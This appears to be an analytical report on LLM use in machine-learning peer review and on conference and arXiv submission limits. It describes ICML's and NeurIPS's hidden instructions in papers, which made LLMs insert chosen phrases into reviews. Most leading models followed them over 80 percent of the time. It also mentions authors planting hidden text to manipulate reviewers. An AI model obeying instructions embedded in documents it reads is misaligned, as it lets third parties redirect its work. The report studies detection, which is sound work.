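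Choosing the watermark phrases at random also protects reviewers whose style resembles an LLM's. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, points out that a low average error rate does not help these reviewers. A test based on style will wrongly flag the same person again and again. Past reviews are also an unreliable guide to how people write now, since reviewers may pick up habits from the AI text they read. The watermark's limit on false matches holds even if those habits change, because the organisers choose the phrases without regard to how anyone writes.

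A match is therefore very strong evidence that an LLM processed the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review, but it does not show that the LLM formed the review's judgement. Shah and colleagues say they did not assess the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They also say the method may catch only some of the most careless violations, although most of the leading models they tested before the submission deadline followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time.

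### Who paid the penalty

ICML deleted 795 flagged reviews by 506 reviewers. For 51 of the reviewers, more than half of the reviews they had submitted were flagged, so ICML also deleted the rest of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for active submissions, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they were responsible, about 2 percent of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they had no paper that could be rejected this way. Area chairs then had to look for new reviewers for the papers that had lost reviews.

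The same test flagged about 2.9 percent of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, or nearly 1,000, but ICML took no action on them. Many may have been legitimate, since Policy B allowed reviewers to upload the paper to an LLM and use one to polish their text. Others may have been written entirely by an LLM, which Policy B forbade. The watermark cannot distinguish between these cases, and Saha and colleagues found that text detectors cannot do so reliably either.

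Agarwal and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing before the conference that allowing polishing would rule out certain detection tools and that ICML could not realistically check whether reviewers used a privacy-compliant service. Even so, a reviewer under Policy A could lose a paper for copying a few sentences from an LLM, while one under Policy B who had an LLM write every review would probably lose nothing. This gives reviewers a reason to ask for the permissive policy next time, and if they do, fewer people will be left to review for authors who want the ban.

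### One percent caught, 22.5 percent admitted

In July 2026, after the decisions, Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers and area chairs and received 1,486 valid responses. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5 percent) reported using an LLM. But the flagged reviews made up only about 1 percent of all reviews and 1.5 percent of those under the ban.

| Sign of LLM use under the ban | Counted among | Share (%) |
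|---|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases | Reviews | 1.5 |
| Both hidden phrases in at least one review | Reviewers | About 4.5 |
| Admitted any use | Surveyed reviewers | 22.5 |
| Pangram found AI or mixed text | Sample of reviews | 48 |

The first and third figures are hard to compare because one counts reviews and the other counts people. If a reviewer used an LLM for one paper out of five, only one of their five reviews would count toward the first figure, but they would count fully toward the third. The second row converts the watermark result to a share of reviewers so that it can be compared with the survey. About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban, and ICML caught 506 of them, or roughly 4.5 percent.

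Most of the remaining gap exists because the methods count different things. The survey covered any use of an LLM during the review process. The most common uses were polishing the review and understanding the paper, which can both be done without putting LLM output based on the paper into the review. The ban prohibited these uses, but the watermark was not designed to find them.

The survey also left out the people ICML had caught. If we include them and assume the respondents were typical, about 26 percent of reviewers under the ban used an LLM, and the watermark caught about one in six of them. But the respondents were probably more conscientious than average. ICML gives its best reviewers a Gold award, and 41 percent of the reviewers in the survey had one, compared with 25 percent of all reviewers. Adjusting for these awards raised the share who admitted breaking the ban only slightly,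 to 23.3 percent, but it could not correct for people who broke the ban without admitting it or who did not answer.

If the watermark worked as well in practice as in the tests, wholesale copying was rare under the ban. At a success rate of 80 percent, the 795 flagged reviews would mean that about 1,000 of 53,000 reviews were copied wholesale. But the success rate during the actual reviewing is unknown and could have been much lower.

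Reviewers broke the permissive rule, Policy B, more often than the ban. Of 425 reviewers under Policy B, 36.5 percent reported at least one forbidden use. They had an LLM brainstorm feedback or questions (24.2 percent), draft an outline or part of the review (16.2 percent), or identify strengths or weaknesses (14.8 percent). Another 40.7 percent used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy did not clearly address. Part of the difference between the policies probably arose because many reviewers under Policy B had asked for it in order to use LLMs. But Policy B is also hard to follow in practice. If a reviewer asks an LLM to explain a proof, it may also point out a gap, giving the reviewer a criticism they didn't ask for.

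### What the experiment compared

The randomised experiment used the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed either policy. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,686 of them to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

| Average outcome | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted (%) | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
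| Review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance, average score and average confidence could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true acceptance rate under the ban could be from about 1.7 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Length may explain some of the difference in ratings, because the gap halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

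In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomised reviewers instead of papers. They included only reviewers who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use, and put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Across 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under the permissive policy were again longer, by 199 characters, but this time area chairs did not rate them higher.

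These results don't rule out an effect of AI on reviews, because both comparisons are between policies, and the groups differed much less in their actual use of AI than the policies suggest. In the first comparison, papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers under the ban. ICML's totals imply that such reviewers wrote roughly two in five of those papers' reviews.

Non-compliance diluted the contrast further. In the second comparison, Pangram classed 48.2 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. The ban therefore changed the classification of only about 13 reviews in 100. If AI text in a review goes with a change of d points in its score, the two groups' averages should differ by

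0.128 × d

The confidence interval includes a difference of about 0.07 points between the groups, so d could be as large as 0.55 points on ICML's six-point scale. The leniency that Sharma and colleagues found at ICLR, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, would produce a difference of only about 0.02 points, which the experiment was far too small to detect.

This calculation assumes that Pangram's classifications are accurate and that the ban affected scores only by reducing AI text. But the ban may have caused a larger drop in uses that Pangram cannot detect, such as asking an LLM to explain a theorem. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some LLM use, compared with 22.5 percent under the ban. If the gap was nearly that wide in the experiment, the result is much better evidence that LLM help of any kind has little effect on scores. However,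 many of the surveyed reviewers had chosen their policy, so the gap was probably narrower among reviewers assigned at random.

Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers' disregard for the rules cannot by itself explain the near-zero effects, because the policies did change behaviour. The data support this. Among reviewers willing to accept either policy, Pangram rated 47 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37 percent under the permissive policy. But reviewers' own preferences seem to have mattered more than the rule, since the figures were 59 percent among those who had asked for the ban and 29 percent among those who had asked for the permissive policy. ICML never imposed the ban on the third of reviewers who wanted to use LLMs, so the experiment cannot show what effect that would have.

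The result can still help organisers choose between these two policies, because a ban like ICML's is unlikely to change the programme much. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as authors' wish to keep their papers out of LLMs or to have a person judge their work. The rule does influence some reviewers. Among those who did not use an LLM and explained why, 61.7 percent mentioned complying with the policy.

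### Leaving the decision to area chairs

ICLR 2026 treated AI text as a possible sign of a bad review, not an offence in itself. Area chairs received the detectors' flags, which carried no automatic penalty, so a reviewer who had used an LLM to phrase a sound criticism was unlikely to be penalised. Many respondents to the ICML survey favoured a similar approach, in which conferences hold reviewers accountable for their reviews without policing the tools they use.

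The drawback is that someone has to read and judge each flagged review, and ICLR's area chairs had about 12 papers each. In November 2025, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected, and it promised to report publicly on irresponsible reviewers. In its later retrospective, ICLR did not say how many papers, if any, it rejected for this reason. It said only that reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews would lose their place in the pool.

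An unrelated security breach makes ICLR's approach harder to evaluate. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Some reviewers then faced threats and pressure to change their scores. ICLR restored the scores from before the authors' replies, froze the discussions and assigned new area chairs, who had to work out how each discussion would probably have ended. This may have left them little time to deal with poor reviews.

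### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions a few months after ICML, and some of its reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, called the method a trap that "presumes bad faith". He thinks conferences should discuss how to use AI in reviewing instead of prohibiting it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said the method might filter out some problematic submissions but would not solve the larger problems of peer review. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the part of the system they can see failing.

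According to the NeurIPS handbook, the rule behind the hidden text barred reviewers from using any LLM except a sanctioned one, and only on papers where NeurIPS specifically allowed it. This exception was for an opt-in experiment in which NeurIPS provided its own LLM and recorded how reviewers used it. The Transmitter, however, writes that reviewers could still use chatbots for background research.

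The method can hurt authors who have done nothing wrong. When Auer found hidden instructions in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, he assumed that the authors had planted them to manipulate the review, which NeurIPS forbids, and he recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation only after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. The organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. But they can reach only reviewers who contact them, and someone who quietly lowered a score might never have done so.

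It is also unclear whether NeurIPS's version protects reviewers from false accusations as well as ICML's did. Atito said she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If only the instruction was the same and the phrases differed, the protection could be just as strong. If the phrases were the same too, a reviewer who habitually wrote them could match in every review without using AI. One of the phrases The Transmitter quotes, "The claims of the paper", is common enough to make this a concern. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

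Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for it and were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI reviews. He has a stake in the method's success, and no survey has measured support for it. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete".

### Deterrence and the cost to co-authors

The best argument for the penalties is that a rule without them mainly restrains honest people. A reviewer who follows the ban spends hours on a paper, while one who ignores it saves that time and gets the same credit. ICML's rejections are a real penalty for breaking the rule. They may also reassure authors who asked for a human review and would otherwise have no reason to expect one.

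Nobody knows yet whether the penalties will deter reviewers. The watermark's existence was public knowledge for almost all of ICML's review period, and ICML still caught 506 people. Most of them may not have heard of it, and they could not have known that ICML would reject so many papers. If ICML repeats the test in 2027 and flags fewer reviews, reviewers may be obeying the rule more or only leaving less evidence. A survey and a sample of detector scores from the same conference would help distinguish between these explanations.

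The loss of trust is just as hard to measure. Auer is right that hidden tests treat everyone as a suspect, but authors' trust matters too, and authors have good reason to resent a review from someone who broke a promise not to use an LLM. ICML could defend its test more easily than most conferences could, because it had offered reviewers a permissive alternative. NeurIPS gave its reviewers much less choice.

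The penalty is hardest to justify for co-authors. ICML had 76,159 authors and 24,661 submissions, so the average paper had at least three authors. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, their author lists had about 1,000 or more entries besides the reviewers at fault. A doctoral student could lose months because a co-author copied an LLM's answer into a review of someone else's paper.

There is some logic to punishing a whole paper for its reciprocal reviewer's offence. Each submission creates work for other people, and the reciprocal reviewer is supposed to review in return on behalf of all the authors. The threat also gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone reliable and remind that person of the rules. Conferences punish whole papers for other offences too. ICML announced "cascading desk rejections" for abuses of peer review such as collusion, and NeurIPS temporarily hides a paper's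 reviews from all its authors if one of them is late with their own reviews.

But co-authors cannot do much more than that. Reviewing is confidential, so they are not supposed to see the papers their colleague is reviewing or check how the reviews were written. The penalty was also the same whether a reviewer had one flagged review or had used an LLM for most of their reviews. Some of the surveyed reviewers suggested banning offenders from submitting for several years. The ban would affect co-authors too, but they would know about it before choosing whom to work with.

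## Can limits on submissions reduce the load?

Limits on submissions can save reviewers some work, but most tried so far are too loose to offset the growth. ICLR's two new caps would have removed at most about a tenth of its 2026 submissions, and the reported total for 2027 was almost three times the 2026 total. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has a much tighter quota, but only since July 2026. These limits apply whether or not an author used AI, so organisers only need to count papers to enforce them.

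### Why cheap papers need a limit

Suppose a researcher is willing to work 500 hours for an acceptance at a leading conference. A weak paper with a 5 percent chance of acceptance is worth 25 hours of work. The researcher won't write it if it takes 200 hours, but if an AI agent cuts that to 10, it makes sense to submit the paper and five more like it. Four reviewers still spend a total of about eight hours on each paper, and 19 out of 20 such papers are rejected.

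Organisers can cap the number of submissions or attach fees or reviewing duties to them. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists examples of both approaches. The database conference VLDB lets each author submit up to 12 papers a year, and the computer vision conference CVPR allowed up to 25 for its 2026 meeting. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charged $100 per submission in 2026, but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper there. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences, asks prolific authors to review more in proportion to what they submit.

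A cap can also improve the average quality of submissions, because authors with more drafts than the cap allows have to choose which to submit. Shah cites some evidence that authors are good at ranking their own work, although co-authors don't always agree on which of their joint papers is better. But a cap doesn't stop someone from submitting a single bad paper.

### ICLR's two caps

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, of which at most one may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI.

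The program chairs say the 20-paper cap is meant to stop people from flooding the conference with slop and from using co-authors to get around the one-paper rule on a large scale. They find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, and think they could have defended a much lower cap. But junior members of large research groups cannot always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a tighter cap at short notice might have hurt them.

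ICLR reports that under 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, that many of them had acceptance rates well below the average, and that none had more than 20 papers accepted. The cap therefore excludes very few papers that the conference would have accepted, but it also does little to reduce the number of submissions. If there were 120 such authors with 25 papers each, a cap of 20 would have removed at most 600 papers, or 3 percent of the total.

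The one-paper rule could remove more. In 2026, about 1,560 of the 3,900 papers without a qualified reviewer had an author with more than one such paper. If these 1,560 papers came in pairs from the same authors, the rule would have removed half of them, or 4 percent of all submissions. If they came in sets of five, it would have removed about 6 percent. Reviewers were also likely to reject these papers, since the 3,900 as a group had about half the usual acceptance rate.

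Neither cap limits the number of authors, so 20,000 newcomers could each submit one paper without breaking the rules. This may partly explain why submissions still rose so steeply, although the total might have been higher without the caps.

ICLR warned authors who were over its submission limit when they registered their abstracts. If they were still over it at the deadline for full papers, ICLR would reject their excess papers at random. This method is simple, but it can reject more papers than necessary. Suppose two authors have 21 papers each, one over the limit, and share one of them. Rejecting the shared paper would bring both within the limit, but a random choice from the first author's papers has only a 1 in 21 chance of picking it. If it picks any other paper, ICLR also has to reject one of the second author's. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes choosing the papers by optimisation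 instead, and estimates from 11 years of ICLR data that this could avoid up to 19 percent of the rejections caused by a limit.

### Naming the authors

The chairs describe a third measure as part of the same strategy, although ICLR has used it since it began open reviewing. After the decisions, ICLR publishes the authors' names with every paper, including rejected ones. If authors withdraw a paper after the deadline, ICLR names them immediately. The chairs argue that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to have their names on it whatever the outcome.

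In its call for papers, ICLR reminded first-time authors of this and asked anyone not completely sure that everything in their paper was correct to keep working and submit next year. It asked experienced authors to submit their "slow science" instead of projects they can now finish in half the time.

Public naming has not been a strong deterrent so far, since ICLR's submissions grew rapidly for years while it was in place. It probably works best on people with a reputation to lose. A student who just wants a publication for their CV and doesn't plan to stay in research risks much less.

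### Newcomers and gift authorship

The one-paper rule affects some newcomers more than others. A doctoral student whose supervisor has published at NeurIPS can submit several papers, because the supervisor counts as the qualified reviewer. But a student at a university with no established machine learning group can submit only one, and so can a computational biologist who has published only in biology journals, however good their work is. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that the rules may constrain established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers.

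The chairs reply that they don't want to exclude anyone for lack of academic qualifications. They say the limit helps all authors, including first-time ones, by giving every paper a better chance of a fair review, and that the burden on most authors would be worse without it. This is a reasonable defence of limiting newcomers to a few papers, but a weaker one of limiting them to one, because the chairs also say that many papers from this group were excellent. A newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back or send it to another conference, where it will also need reviewers.

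The rule also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified researcher who did none of the work. A newcomer with five papers could submit them all by putting such a person on four of them. The chairs admit that this creates a market for "gift authorships". They say they are watching for such arrangements, ask people to report them, and trust senior researchers to refuse.

The reviewing duty does little to discourage gift authorship. Anyone on three or more ICLR papers must review at least six, but that minimum doesn't rise with further papers. A researcher who lends their name to 20 papers owes six reviews, while the papers need about 78. If the co-authors are unqualified and each appears on only one or two of the papers, they may owe none. A duty proportional to the number of papers, like the one at ACL Rolling Review, would require much more reviewing from researchers who lend their names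 to many papers.

### TMLR's yearly budget

TMLR has no deadlines, so it cannot recruit thousands of reviewers for a single round. When it opened in 2022, it had just over 150 action editors, who do the work of area chairs, and more than 1,500 reviewers. It said it could handle only 150 submissions a month. The number of editors seems to have set that limit. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an editor takes 12 papers a year by default and a reviewer takes six. At those rates, 150 editors can handle 150 papers a month, while 1,500 reviewers could cover 250 with three reviews each.

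The journal used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days, but by the time it introduced individual quotas in July 2026, it was receiving that many in only 19. At that rate it would receive about 9,600 a year and need some 800 editors handling 12 papers each. Its plan in 2022 had been to stop accepting submissions for a while if it ran out of capacity.

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* gives each author a yearly budget and charges every author of a paper a cost that falls with the number of co-authors. The journal uses Shah's formula and sets two values: an author may submit two papers a year if they always write alone, or nine if their papers always have nine authors. Each author starts with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

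1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

The exponent p is set so that nine nine-author papers use up exactly the budget of 2. The sum must therefore equal 4.5 when a = 9, which gives p ≈ 0.54. Reviewers and action editors get twice the budget.

| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
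| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

For example, a doctoral student submits one paper alone, which takes 1 from her budget, and then two papers with two colleagues each, which take 0.45 each. She has about 0.11 left, which is too little even for a paper with nine authors, so she has to wait until next year to submit again. If one of her colleagues had already used up his budget, she could not have submitted their joint paper.

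Shah designed the rule as a compromise between counting each paper in full toward every author's limit and dividing it equally among them. Counting in full treats a member of a large team the same as someone who writes alone. Equal division would let an author submit ten times as many papers by adding nine names to each. Shah assumes that the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of the credit equal to 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a), a model that earlier researchers checked against surveys. If the amount a paper counts toward the limit falls no faster than this share, adding names cannot increase a lead author's total credit.

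With TMLR's settings, however, adding co-authors reduces the share of an author's budget that each paper uses faster than it reduces the credit the author earns. An author who submits two papers alone can earn a credit of 2. By adding eight spurious co-authors to every paper, that author could submit nine papers and earn 0.35 for each, or about 3.2 in total. Shah acknowledges that the rule loses its resistance to padding when p is below 1. But the eight co-authors would have to use their whole TMLR budget for the year on someone else's papers, so this works only with people who don't plan to submit their own.

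TMLR's quota also counts papers that editors reject without review, so an author can't send in many weak papers and hope that one gets through. People who open duplicate accounts to evade the quota risk a lifetime ban. Some journals outside computer science have similar limits. The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory (JPART) limits an author to three manuscripts in a calendar year, or two if the editors rejected both without review.

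TMLR's quota seems the most likely of these measures to reduce the load, because it can limit an ordinary productive researcher and it rewards people who review. It could still fail if the extra papers come mostly from people who submit only once or twice.

### Rejecting weak papers early

A conference can also take every submission but spend less time reviewing the weak ones. At AAAI, a first set of reviewers reads every paper, the conference rejects those that do badly, and only the rest get a second round of reviews. According to a forum post on CSPaper, a weak source, AAAI rejected about 13,000 of 29,000 papers in the first stage for its 2026 conference, and up to 67 percent in the busiest areas.

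If each paper gets two reviews in the first stage and those that pass get two more, 29,000 papers need about 90,000 reviews instead of 116,000, or 22 percent fewer. But some good papers will be rejected in the first stage. If each reviewer has a 25 percent chance of misjudging a good paper, their errors are independent, and AAAI rejects a paper only when both reviewers dislike it, it would reject 1 good paper in 16. The share could be higher, because two reviewers who don't know a topic may misjudge a paper for the same reason.

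Limits on submissions also shift some of the load to other conferences. According to a prediction in the same forum post, many of the rejected papers would go to ICLR next.

Another proposal is for area chairs to reject clearly weak papers before review, as TMLR's action editors already can. If an area chair needs 15 minutes to look at a paper and four reviewers need eight hours in total, this saves time as long as the area chair rejects more than 1 paper in 32. For example, if area chairs at ICLR 2026 had rejected 40 percent of the papers that the conference went on to turn down and 5 percent of those it accepted, ICLR would have saved about 23,000 reviews, or 30 percent, and lost about 270 good papers.

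Nobody knows whether area chairs could be that accurate in 15 minutes. They may be more likely to reject a clumsy paper by an honest beginner than polished slop. Requiring a second area chair to agree would prevent many wrongful rejections. If each had a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good paper and their errors were independent, both would reject only 1 in 400 good papers.

### What arXiv changed

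arXiv does not review papers, but its volunteer moderators check whether each submission belongs there and meets basic scholarly standards. They have had to deal with a similar flood. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Submissions to the category for artificial intelligence, cs.AI, have grown more than sixfold since 2024, according to 闻乐 (2026), while the other categories have roughly doubled.

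arXiv first restricted the kinds of papers that are easiest to generate. In *Attention Authors* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, it announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and said that LLMs had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. It described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, 404 Media reported. The rule saves moderators work, but it gives authors of surveys a new reason to submit them to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are already overloaded.

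Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). Previously, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough for many new authors. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish to arXiv". The mathematics section still endorses some authors automatically if they have an institutional address and have also registered a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted (*Math Endorsement*).

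Endorsement is easy to get for someone with colleagues in the field, since endorsers only have to know the person or see that the paper suits the subject. It is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a careless author can get it from a friendly colleague. It can be hard to get for outsiders who know nobody in the field, because they have to write to strangers, however careful their work is.

arXiv's one-year ban of May 2026 is a penalty for individual papers, imposed only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what an LLM produced. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich's examples, which include fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. In his view, such evidence means readers "can't trust anything in the paper".

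CERN Courier (2026) gives further details from Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report those that get through. After the year, authors can ask to return, but arXiv may require their first few submissions, typically three, to be peer-reviewed. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend thousands of people in a large physics collaboration, and would leave the collaboration to discipline the member at fault.

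Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. An author can avoid the penalty by checking the references and deleting any remarks the model left in the text. That is partly what arXiv wants, but a thin paper with real references still takes up a moderator's time. CERN Courier reports that arXiv's rejection rate has risen and that the number of papers held for closer checks has risen faster, though it gives no percentages for either.

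On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited everyone to two new submissions a month, in every field. Papers that moderators decline also count toward the limit. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers one person can reasonably produce with AI. Moderators used to restrict individuals who submitted far more than seemed possible, but AI has made it unclear how many papers that is.

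The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. The 113 papers that Kevin Zhu claimed for 2025 would have needed only five submitters, and he had many students as co-authors. Counting every author, as ICLR does, would prevent this, but it would also block physicists who appear on dozens of papers from large collaborations.

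In October, the first month under the limit, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. Growth did not slow that month, but submissions vary with the season and one month is too short to judge the limit's effect.

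## Could AI do the reviewing?

AI can already do part of a reviewer's job. It finds many errors in papers for less than a dollar each, but it is weak at judging how important a paper is, and its scores depend heavily on which model is used. In official trials, conferences have used AI to give authors feedback before submission, comment on reviewers' drafts, and write a review to appear beside the human ones. None of these trials replaced a human reviewer.

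### Feedback for authors before they submit

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) checks a paper for errors and suggests improvements. Google offered it to authors at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025, and at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR in 2026. Only the authors see the feedback, and NeurIPS ruled out using it in any part of its review process. For ICLR 2027, each author could have one paper checked (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Google promised not to train its models on the papers.

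Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain why they did not simply give an LLM the whole paper. Checking a long proof takes more reasoning than a model can fit into one answer. Running the model many times finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. In their example, each run lists 10 possible problems and has a 10 percent chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs would give the author about 100 possible problems to read and, if the runs were independent, would still miss the critical error about a third of the time.

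PAT instead divides the paper into sections by theme and uses more computing time on the harder ones. Separate AI agents check each section with access to the full paper. A final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch theorems or papers that the other agents made up.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. PAT found 26 of the errors, while a single run of the underlying model found 16. Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many false alarms PAT raised. The errors had led to public corrections or retractions, so the model's training data may have included information about some of them.

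The other evidence comes from surveys of authors who used PAT.

| Authors' answers | STOC (%) | ICML (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97 | 92.1 |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| PAT found gaps in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6 | 35.4 |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | – | 31 |

According to *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, the 35.4 percent covers only authors whose papers contained theory. All these figures come from authors' own answers, published by Google and the conference organisers, who both have an interest in the programme's success. ICML received 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. The share of ICML authors who found the feedback very or mostly helpful also differs between the two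 reports, at 90.7 percent in the paper and 73.3 percent in the retrospective.

Still, authors have little reason to falsely report gaps in their own proofs, so PAT probably did find real errors in many papers. The false alarms matter less here than in a review, because authors know their paper best and can ignore a bad suggestion. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that weak papers may look stronger once the obvious mistakes are gone, which would make them harder for reviewers to recognise.

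### Feedback for reviewers on their drafts

ICLR tested AI feedback on reviews in a randomised trial in autumn 2024. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system that checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system could send private suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore. It had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not propose new criticisms.

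Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 of ICLR's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the others needed no changes, and the feedback for 829 failed an automatic quality check. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the selected reviews that needed no changes. But even if reviewers revised none of the selected reviews that got no feedback, they still revised 22.4 percent of all selected reviews, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

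Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because Thakkar and colleagues chose reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, and because the revised reviews were usually longer, which people tend to mistake for quality. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted fewer than one in five suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

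The feedback seems to have made some reviews more specific without changing which papers ICLR accepted. It also gave reviewers slightly more to do, so it doesn't help conferences cope with more papers.

NeurIPS went further in 2026 with an experiment that let volunteer reviewers converse with an LLM. For each paper, it randomly assigned the volunteers to work without the LLM, use it freely, or use it with structured guidance. Area chairs then rated the reviews without knowing which group each came from. NeurIPS does not seem to have published the results yet.

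### An AI review beside the human ones

The largest trial took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper also had at least two human reviews in the first round.

The system used GPT-5, according to Verma. It examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The whole set of reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

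Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, who rated AI and human reviews on a five-point scale. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch. But 49.4 percent agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8 percent said it changed their view of the paper.

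These answers are a better guide to whether people liked the AI reviews than to whether the reviews improved decisions. Participation was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs. Only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs. Every paper in full review had an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews led AAAI to accept better papers.

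Biswas and colleagues also used an LLM to plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, then checked how many the system found. For comparison, they had an LLM review the same papers with a single prompt, which is closer to what a reviewer gets by pasting a paper into a chatbot.

| Planted flaw | Single prompt (% found) | AAAI system (% found) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1 | 76.4 |
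| Experiments | 51.6 | 75.5 |
| Story | 35.3 | 67.3 |
| Presentation | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Significance | 26.0 | 44.8 |
| All | 42.9 | 63.9 |

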